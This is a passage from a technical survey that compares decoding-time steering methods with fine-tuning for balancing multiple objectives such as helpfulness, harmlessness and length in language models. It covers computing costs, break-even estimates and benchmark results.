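| Reward head only | 1.04 | 3.1 GB | 3.43 |
| Reward head and contrastive signal | 2.18 | 3.1 GB | 3.95 |
| GenARM | 2.80 | 6.4 GB | 3.74 |
| ARGS | 5.13 | 10.2 GB | 3.19 |

The reward head added only 4% to the computing time, but it improved the grade much less than GenARM did. Most of the full method's extra time came from the contrastive signal, which needs a second pass through the base model. DeAL, which generates ahead before scoring, took 16.83 times as long as the unsteered model. Several reward heads could use the same hidden states, so extra attributes would add little computation, but Kim and colleagues tested only one head.

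UniARM can fold its adapter into the reward model's weights by multiplying each row of a weight matrix by the matching scale factor and adding the shift to the layer's bias. This removes the adapter's small overhead, so the reward model runs as fast as one without an adapter. However, the folded weights work for only one set of preferences, so users with different preferences would need separate copies.

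The controller can also run at only some tokens. *Length Value Model* (2026), which steers response length, skips its value model when the next token is fairly predictable (base-model entropy below 0.5). The value model then runs at 19.5% of steps, which cuts generation time from 4.55 to 1.90 times that of unsteered generation. Skipping suits attributes that depend on high-entropy tokens, but it is riskier for harmlessness because the base model may assign a high probability to a harmful continuation.

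### Speculative sampling

Speculative sampling uses a cheap model to draft several tokens, then checks them all in one pass of an expensive model. Checking is fast because a transformer can process several known tokens at once. The program accepts a drafted token with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{p}{q}\right)$$

where $q$ is the token's probability under the cheap model and $p$ is its probability under the expensive one. After a rejection, the program draws a replacement from the tokens that the cheap model underrated and discards the rest of the draft.

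Suppose the faster model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 40%, while the slower model gives each 50%. The program always accepts "No", accepts "Yes" five times out of six, and replaces each rejected "Yes" with "No". Each word then appears 50% of the time, as it would with the slower model alone, so the speed-up does not change the probability of any text.

Language model arithmetic can draft tokens with some of a formula's terms and evaluate the others only once every few tokens. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B with a four-term formula that combined the model with formal, angry and sports-related prompts. Model calls per token fell from 4.00 to 1.44, and the time per token fell from 97.0 to 46.1 milliseconds. The model alone took 24.9 milliseconds per token, so the formula took 1.9 times as long with drafting and 3.9 times as long without it.

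Drafting tokens saves less computation as steering gets stronger, because the drafts then differ more from the final distribution and the program rejects more tokens. It saves no computation on classifier terms, since the program has to evaluate them at every token.

*Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does without a separate reward model. It fine-tunes the small drafting model on human preferences, and the large, frozen model checks the drafts. The check compares the large model with the drafting model as it was before preference training. Otherwise, the large model would often reject tokens simply because people prefer them.

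With Llama 3 8B, this method took 10.7 seconds per response, compared with 6.5 for the unsteered model and 58.0 for best-of-10. It achieved about 70% of best-of-10's gain in reward. The experiments used a single reward. A new set of preference weights would require another drafting model or a way to combine several.

### Where the time goes in blockwise decoding

Blockwise decoding with $K$ continuations generates $K$ tokens for every one it keeps. A GPU can generate the continuations in parallel, so generation time may increase less than total computation. Blockwise decoding may also need fewer samples than best-of-$N$ sampling. In Mudgal and colleagues' test, six continuations per block matched best-of-50 on length.

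Either generating or scoring can take longer, depending on the length of the text and the software. In *DARC* (2026), which chooses among complete responses from Llama 3.1 8B, generating candidates took at least 96.5% of the time. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), generating a pool of short responses took 0.65 seconds, while scoring a pool with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took an average of 2.4 seconds and used 18 to 22 GiB of memory. Generation was quicker partly because it used faster software. For long answers, generation took about 11 seconds. Using a separate reward model for each of three objectives would roughly triple the scoring time, which matters far more for short responses.

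A program can also sample more continuations for early blocks than for later ones. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) sample, for example, 6, 3, 2 and 1 continuations for four blocks instead of 3 for each. They found that the variance of candidates' rewards fell by 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth, so extra samples are most useful at the start.

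Quamar and colleagues also tested early sampling in beam search, which keeps several partial responses at each step. With Llama 3.1 8B and the same total computing budget, the steered reply beat an unsteered one 82.2% of the time with more samples early, 78.5% with equal numbers throughout and 75.3% with more samples late. They suggest using a weighted sum of rewards for several objectives but report no results for it. Early sampling may also suit some objectives poorly. For example, they note that the final return statement can be the critical part of a program.

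### Access to the model

Even a method that takes little computing time and memory can't be used if the model's provider doesn't expose what it needs. PPLM needs the weights, because it computes gradients through the network, and Kim and colleagues' reward head needs the hidden states. GeDi, GenARM and multi-objective decoding need next-token probabilities, preferably for the whole vocabulary. Blockwise decoding needs only text, if the model can continue a partial response, and best-of-K needs only complete responses.

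Many hosted models return only text, or probabilities for just a few tokens. Han and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 using its five most probable tokens, but a controller cannot promote a token that the provider leaves out. Requesting one token at a time can also require resending the prompt for every token.

*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) removes the usual requirement for a shared vocabulary, but generation takes 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as with the base model alone. A faster setting takes about twice as long as the base model and keeps roughly 80% of the safety benefit. A separate classifier that reads candidate text doesn't need a shared vocabulary either, because it can split the text into its own tokens.

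### Paying once or paying per token

Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation up front but adds none to each token generated afterward. Steering with a small reward model takes less computation to train but adds some to every token. FaRMA, for example, took 1.8 seconds longer per summary than the fine-tuned models, so generating 2,000 summaries uses up each GPU-hour saved on training. ARGS took 18 seconds longer per summary, so it uses up that hour after only 200.

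Parameter counts give a more general estimate. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text, and generation takes about two. Suppose the alternative to steering is to fine-tune $m$ copies of the base model, each on $D$ tokens, and the reward model has $N_r$ parameters and also trains on $D$ tokens. The costs are equal after the following number of generated tokens:

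$$T\approx 3D\,\frac{m\,N_{\text{base}}-N_r}{N_r}$$

The table applies this to a 65-billion-parameter base model and one 7-billion-parameter reward model that covers two objectives, as PARM does. The calculations use 10 million training tokens and 300-token replies, and exclude the computation needed to read prompts.

| Alternative to steering | Models fine-tuned | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
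| One model with fixed weights on the objectives | 1 | 0.8 million replies |
| Parameter merging | 2 | 1.8 million replies |
| A separate model for each of 11 weight settings | 11 | 10 million replies |

Fine-tuning uses less total compute than steering only once the number of replies passes the break-even point. A service that sends 100,000 replies a day would reach the three break-even points after about 8, 18 and 101 days. They would come later with reinforcement learning, which also has to generate responses during training, and sooner if only small adapters were trained.

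If the reward model is as large as the base model, steering saves no training compute compared with fine-tuning one model, and it doubles the compute needed to generate each token. In that case, steering makes sense only if users need different reward weights.

The estimate also leaves out how efficiently a server can handle many users. With GenARM, a server can use the same loaded models for users with different preferences and process their requests together, because only the final arithmetic differs. Parameter merging produces a different set of weights for each preference, so the server has to hold several large models or keep rebuilding one. Merging is therefore most efficient when many users choose the same few settings.

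## How decoding-time methods compare with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also let users choose among trade-offs, and it requires no separate controller during generation. A developer can train a new model for each set of reward weights, average the parameters of several models, or train one model that takes the reward weights as an input.

### Three ways to fine-tune for several objectives

Multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF) trains a model to maximise a weighted sum of the rewards. The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each set of weights needs its own training run. If the weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, covering every combination takes 11 runs for two objectives and 66 for three.

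MODPO also trains one model per setting, but it learns from preference pairs, as DPO does. It starts with a policy $\pi_1$ that someone has already tuned for one objective, and uses it as that objective's reward. For any policy $\pi$, let $\Delta(\pi)$ be how much further $\pi$ has raised the preferred response's log-probability above the base model's than it has raised the other response's. If $\pi$ is ideal for the weighted total, the gap in the second reward is whatever remains after subtracting the first objective's share. The loss on a pair labelled for the second objective is therefore

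$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_2}\big[\Delta(\pi)-w_1\,\Delta(\pi_1)\big]\Big)$$

Suppose both weights are 0.5 and $\Delta(\pi_1)$ is 2. The first objective already accounts for a gap of 1, so only a gap larger than 1 counts as a preference on the second objective.

Parameter merging needs one fine-tuned model per objective. Its best-known version, rewarded soups, averages their parameters in proportion to the user's weights:

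$$\theta=\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

Merging models produces a single model that runs at normal speed, but the models must share an architecture and a starting point. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a variant, Bone Soups, that trains each model on a skewed mixture of all the rewards and then converts the user's reward weights into merging coefficients. This lets the merged model reach trade-offs beyond those of the models it combines.

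A weight-conditioned model needs only one training run. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) fine-tunes a model on prompts that include reward scores. During generation, it converts the user's weights into target scores and puts them in the prompt. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which puts the weights themselves in the prompt and trains with PPO.

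### Why averaging parameters can miss the best policy

Shi and colleagues prove that merging can fail with the usual KL penalty because, for some networks and rewards, no average of the single-objective models gives the best policy for the user's weights.

A made-up network with one parameter, $\theta$, shows how this happens. It chooses among three responses with logits of $1+\theta$, $1-\theta$ and $1.5\,\theta^2$. The ideal policy for one objective has $\theta=1$, and the ideal policy for the other has $\theta=-1$. At equal weights, the ideal compromise averages the two policies' logits, while merging averages their parameters, which gives $\theta=0$.

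| Policy | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective 1, $\theta=1$ | 57% | 8% | 35% |
| Objective 2, $\theta=-1$ | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| Ideal at equal weights | 27% | 27% | 45% |
| Merged, $\theta=0$ | 42% | 42% | 16% |

Response C is fairly good on both objectives, so it should become the most likely, but merging makes it the least likely. Other merging ratios don't help, because A and B are equally likely only at $\theta=0$. Multi-objective decoding (MOD) averages the logits and gets the ideal policy exactly.

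Averaging the parameters of fine-tuned models is equivalent to averaging their logits when the models differ only in a final linear layer, because the logits are linear in that layer's parameters. The results can differ when the models differ in earlier layers. For example, an attention layer multiplies two matrices, so reversing the sign of both leaves its output unchanged. Averaging the original matrices with the reversed ones gives zero, even though the two models behave identically.

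The theorem shows that merging can fail, not that it often does. Models fine-tuned briefly from the same starting point usually have similar parameters, which tends to make averaging them work better. Even when a good merge exists, its coefficients may differ from the weights the user gave the rewards.

### Multi-objective decoding against fine-tuned models

Shi and colleagues compared MOD with merging and retraining on three tasks, all with 7-billion-parameter models. For summaries and assistant replies, they tuned Llama 2 with PPO on one reward at a time. For safety, they tuned Alpaca on preference pairs with DPO and several variants that use other penalties.

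| Task | Objectives | MOD against merging | MOD against retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Quality, faithfulness | Generally better | Generally better than MORLHF |
| Assistant replies | Pairs from helpfulness, harmlessness and humour | Better on every pair | Behind MORLHF on harmlessness against humour |
| Safety | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Generally better | Slightly behind MODPO |

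With equal weights on all three assistant objectives, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than merging's. The direction of this difference is more meaningful than the percentage, because a reward's zero point is arbitrary. If merging's total were 1 and MOD's were 1.128, adding 1 to both would halve the advantage to 6.4% without changing any of the generated text.

MORLHF and MOD have the same ideal policy if they use the same KL penalty, so any differences between them must come from imperfect training, from mixing predictions one token at a time, or from how each method picks its tokens. This may be why the better method varies between tasks. A PPO run with unsuitable settings can fall well short of its target, so a retrained model's performance is not necessarily an upper limit for decoding-time methods.

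MODPO's lead on safety was small and applies only to the usual KL penalty. But for a developer who already knows which balance they want, MODPO gives a slightly better result than MOD and needs one model during generation instead of two.

These frontiers plot reward without the KL divergence, so one method could have earned more reward simply by moving further from the base model.

### Reward at equal KL divergence

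Mudgal and colleagues controlled for this by comparing methods at the same divergence from the base model. They trained PPO, DPO and IPO (a relative of DPO with a different penalty against overfitting) several times each with different penalty strengths. They then plotted reward against divergence for these models, for controlled decoding at various strengths, and for best-of-K at various values of $K$. They focused on divergences below 10 because models showed clear signs of overfitting beyond that.

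All the methods used PaLM 2-XXS. DPO and IPO trained on fresh samples from the model instead of a fixed dataset, which made them stronger competitors. The table gives the results for blockwise decoding with CD-Q.

| Reward | Against fine-tuning | Against best-of-K |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Better than PPO, DPO and IPO | About equal, with K = 6 against K = 50 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Much better than PPO and IPO | Worse |
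| Summary quality | Better than IPO | Worse |

Length gave the clearest result partly because, unlike most rewards, it can be measured exactly by a program, which leaves no scoring errors to exploit. Controlled decoding did less well with the learned rewards, and its prefix scorers predicted human preferences much less accurately than the reward model did.

Best-of-K also beat PPO on length at equal divergence. Mudgal and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that best-of-K comes close to the best possible reward for a given divergence. Much of blockwise decoding's advantage over fine-tuning may therefore come from choosing among samples, which the fine-tuned models did not do.

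Mudgal and colleagues also tested DPO with the same number of samples as blockwise decoding. For $K$ = 4, 8 and 16, they compared blockwise decoding on the base model with best-of-$K$ on the DPO model. Blockwise decoding still produced longer replies at the same divergence, and its lead grew with $K$. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they applied both methods to the DPO model with four samples, and the two performed about equally.

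Combining the two approaches also needed fewer samples. Blockwise decoding with $K=8$ on the DPO model matched or slightly beat blockwise decoding with $K=32$ on the base model, at a total divergence of about 5. DPO contributed half of that divergence, so decoding had to supply only the other half. This makes sense given that the divergence limit for blockwise decoding on a two-block reply is 2.4 at $K=8$ and 5.0 at $K=32$. The prefix scorer worked on the DPO model although it had not been trained on that model's text.

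All these comparisons with fine-tuning used a single reward, which in one case covered both helpfulness and harmlessness. Mudgal and colleagues included no fine-tuned model in the test that added brevity, explaining that PPO, DPO and IPO would need retraining for every combination. Retraining for one combination would have shown how much reward a user loses in exchange for being able to change the reward weights without retraining.

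### Results with several rewards since 2025

Other tests with several rewards did include fine-tuned models, and decoding did better in some of them. GenARM roughly matched retraining on helpfulness and harmlessness, and adding Han and colleagues' value functions worked better than fine-tuning on the sum of three summary rewards. In two papers from 2026, fine-tuning did better.

*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) uses evolutionary search to find good combinations of frozen expert models. On a safety task with two objectives, the results of MOD and rewarded soups stayed on a single curve between the two experts. MORLHF covered a much wider range, and the evolutionary method matched it. On an assistant task, MORLHF covered a wider range than any method that combined existing models. The paper attributes the remaining gap to "the structural cost of composing frozen experts", since combinations can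 reach only a limited region.

Some of MOD's shortfall may instead come from weak steering, which Hamidieh and colleagues reduced by scaling up the combined change.

The other paper, *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026), compares fine-tuning with PARM. It presents MOPO, which favours one primary objective while keeping the others above minimum levels; SITAlign does something similar during decoding. MOPO learns directly from preference pairs. Because a limited dataset can make a model look better than it is, MOPO applies the minimums to a deliberately pessimistic estimate of each secondary objective. During training, it periodically resets each minimum to a fraction of the level a recent version of the model achieved.

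The table gives average normalised rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order. The standard deviations over five runs ranged from 0.01 to 0.06.

| Model | PARM | MOPO |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.29, 0.26 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 0.38, 0.37 | 0.43, 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.47 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.45, 0.48 | 0.53, 0.51 |

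Agnihotri and colleagues tested these five models on four pairs of rewards, for a total of 20 comparisons. MOPO did better on one reward and no worse on the other in at least 14 comparisons, and PARM did so in three. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs, but Llama's gain in helpfulness, from 0.40 to 0.48, is much larger.

With three objectives, neither MOPO nor PARM was better on all of them. On Zephyr, MOPO scored higher on helpfulness (0.39 against 0.31) and humour (0.22 against 0.17), but lower on harmlessness (0.17 against 0.23). MODPO scored no more than 0.08 on any of the three.

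MOPO's lead calls for caution because the table shows PARM only at the weight setting with the highest rewards, so it doesn't compare whole frontiers. Agnihotri and colleagues did plot frontiers for phi-1.5, the smallest model, and MOPO's was as good as PARM's or better.

The PARM baseline may also differ from the published method. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), a longer work that covers MOPO, describes PARM as grouping prompts into clusters and applying two policies to each cluster. In PARM's published design, a reward model guides a frozen language model. If the experiments used clusters instead, they provide little evidence about PARM as a decoding method.

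### How closely the text follows the weights

A fine-tuned model can earn high rewards and still respond poorly to the weights. MOC addresses this by adding a penalty to the usual weighted reward:

$$\max_\theta\;\;c_1\sum_i p_i\,J_i\;-\;c_2\,\max\big(0,\;\text{MSE}(\bar R,p)-\phi\big)$$

Here $p$ is the list of preference weights, $J_i$ is the PPO objective for reward $i$, and $\bar R$ is the list of average rewards. MSE is the mean squared difference between the rewards and the weights. The penalty applies only when this difference exceeds $\phi$, which He and colleagues set to 0.1. Each training step works as follows:

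1. Draw a set of weights for each prompt and write it at the start of the prompt.
2. Generate a response and score it with every reward model.
3. Choose $c_1$ and $c_2$, which add up to 1, so that the update improves both parts of the objective if possible.
4. Update the model with PPO.

Step 3 is to find the shortest weighted average of the two parts' gradients. If the gradients are at right angles and have lengths of 3 and 1, their weights are 0.1 and 0.9. Both parts then improve at the same rate, whereas equal weights would improve the first part nine times as fast as the second. MOC estimates this average without extra backward passes, so training takes about as much computation as it would for a single reward. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU.

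A toy game shows why the penalty helps. An agent divides its time between catching fish and gathering wood, which are equally productive. With a plain weighted reward, the agent does best by spending all its time on whichever activity has the larger weight. When the penalty was added, the mix of fish and wood it collected followed the requested proportions.

He and colleagues then tested Llama 2 7B on two pairs of assistant objectives. Kendall's tau measures how closely the order of the results matches the order of the weights, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Each cell gives tau followed by the hypervolume.

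| Method | Weight settings | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 11 | 1.00 / 14.2 | 1.00 / 10.2 |
| RiC | 11 | 0.78 / 6.7 | 0.91 / 9.3 |
| MORLHF | 5 | 1.00 / 6.8 | 1.00 / 9.0 |
| Rewarded soups | 11 | 1.00 / 6.1 | 0.96 / 8.9 |

MOC had the best frontier, but its control was hardly better than that of rewarded soups. With 11 settings there are 55 pairs, so a tau of 0.96 means only one pair was in the wrong order. Tau also doesn't measure the size of each change, so a method whose rewards barely moved could still score 1. MORLHF is at a disadvantage on hypervolume because its hypervolume covers only five settings.

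Control weakened with three objectives. MOC's average tau was 0.66, ranging from 0.51 for helpfulness to 0.83 for harmlessness, and RiC's was 0.33. Putting the weights in the prompt is not enough by itself. When He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B without the penalty, tau fell from 0.96 to 0.56 and hypervolume from 10.9 to 6.3.

MOC treats each weight as a target score for its reward. It rescales the rewards so that an average reply scores 1 and a reply two standard deviations below average scores 0, and a penalty pushes these scores toward the weights. A weight of 0 on harmlessness therefore pushes the model toward unusually harmful replies, whereas in the ideal weighted-reward formula it would only mean that harmlessness doesn't matter. This probably widens the range of trade-offs, but a user might not want or expect it.

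He and colleagues included no decoding-time method in these tests, so the results don't show whether MOC follows the weights better than PARM or UniARM. PARM's results were also fairly evenly spread.

Objectives can also conflict during training, as attribute gradients do in PPLM. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to write summaries that were good and short. In 60% of the training pairs, people preferred the longer summary. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, ordinary weighted training of Llama 3.1 8B improved quality but not conciseness.

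The RACO method adjusts each update toward a direction that improves the objective doing worst. It limits each objective's share of the adjustment to its preference weight, so that a minor objective can't dominate the adjustment. RACO improved both quality and conciseness in the same test, which measured how strongly the model favoured the better of two existing summaries on each objective, not the quality of the summaries it wrote.

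### Fluency and extreme settings

Comparisons that use several rewards seldom measure fluency directly. Shi et al., Agnihotri et al. and He et al. all rely mainly on reward models, which can give high scores to awkward text. FUDGE's couplets met the requirements twice as often as a fine-tuned model's but had higher perplexity. This result on poetry is weak evidence about assistant replies.

He et al. argue that overly severe constraints during decoding can reduce text quality, whereas a fine-tuned model stays coherent. One of their samples suggests that fine-tuning has the same problem. When a user asked how to approach a crocodile, MOC with equal weights on humour and helpfulness suggested enchantments and leather armour, which would add "some protection to your scaley skintemps". With all the weight on helpfulness, the reply was fluent but still gave dangerous advice.

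Extreme weights show a clearer difference between merging and decoding. Shi and colleagues gave harmlessness a negative weight, to reward harmful text, and raised the weight on helpfulness to keep the total at 1. With helpfulness at 5 and harmlessness at −4, MOD still produced readable text, and its harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88. The merged model just repeated the word "Start". Averaging parameters works only near the models being averaged, while MOD recalculates the probabilities at every token.

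This robustness is also a risk for a public service, because a user who can set any weight can turn a model trained to be harmless into a harmful one without further training. Merging and weight-conditioned models carry a similar risk if they accept low weights on safety. A provider can limit the range of weights in any of these designs, but a single model fine-tuned with fixed weights has no weight setting for users to misuse.

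Fine-tuning can also damage attributes a model already had. *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for models trained on six kinds of control task, including one that combined sentiment with topic. Fully fine-tuning Qwen2 72B raised accuracy on the combined task from 70.5% to 76.4% but lowered its score for avoiding toxic text from 93.2% to 90.8%. Steering leaves the original model intact, so a developer can undo a side effect by switching off the controller.

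### Adding an objective or replacing the model

Separate prefix scorers and reward models remain the easiest to extend to a new objective. MOD and rewarded soups need a new full-sized policy, or at least a new adapter, for each one. MORLHF and MODPO need new training runs for every combination that includes the new objective. MOC needs retraining because its model takes a fixed list of weights as input and has a separate value estimator for each objective.

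For a conditioned model, adding new weights is much easier than adding objectives. When He and colleagues tested MOC on four sets of weights absent from training, the results followed the requested order in every set. These weights all lay between settings the model had seen, so the test doesn't show how the model would handle a new kind of request.

MOPO does not let users adjust the weights on each objective. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that users rarely know what a request such as "60% helpful and 40% safe" would mean. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* proposes training a separate output layer for each choice of primary objective, on top of one shared language model. Users would then pick the objective that matters most, which is simpler than setting weights but offers fewer trade-offs.

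Decoding-time methods have an advantage when a developer replaces the base model and the controller transfers to the new one, as CD-Q did within the PaLM 2 family. A developer who fine-tuned the old model has to repeat the training on the new one. However, the new model may already be better at following instructions, so a prompt could be enough for simple attributes.

### Evidence from newer and larger models

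Most tests on newer or larger models compare fine-tuning only with other fine-tuning or with prompts.

| Source | Models | Includes a decoding-time method |
|---|---|---|
| Mudgal and colleagues | PaLM 2-XXS | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Alpaca-7B | Yes |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | phi-1.5 to Llama 3.1 8B | Yes, if PARM ran as designed |
| He and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | No |
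| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | 7 to 72 billion parameters | No |

Zhu and colleagues consider it infeasible to compare directly with methods such as PPLM, because those methods continue a given opening instead of following instructions. This is true of the early experiments, but GenARM and PARM steer models that do follow instructions. Researchers still often test newer decoding methods on older models. *LLMdoctor* (2026), for example, uses Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model, for its comparison with GenARM, MOD, rewarded soups and multi-objective reinforcement learning.

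A larger model may need less steering. On Zhu and colleagues' combined task, Llama 3.1 70B reached 70.2% accuracy with a prompt alone, and the 8B version reached 64.6%. Full fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy by 7.1 percentage points and the larger one's by only 0.9, although a small adapter raised the larger one's by 4.6. It is unknown whether the benefit of steering also shrinks in larger models.

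For reasoning tasks, most of the evidence concerns a single reward for correct reasoning, which doesn't test how well a method balances competing preferences. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) describes a method that uses a small model to draft text and a reward model to help choose among the drafts, while aiming for the distribution that a larger model would produce. On maths and science problems, this method was more accurate than choosing among the small model's samples alone. In some settings it was also more accurate than choosing among the larger model's samples, and it cut response time by up to 28%.

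Hamidieh and colleagues' maths experiment is more relevant because it balanced correctness against length. But it combined several fine-tuned models, so it is stronger evidence for combining specialised models than for steering a single fixed one.
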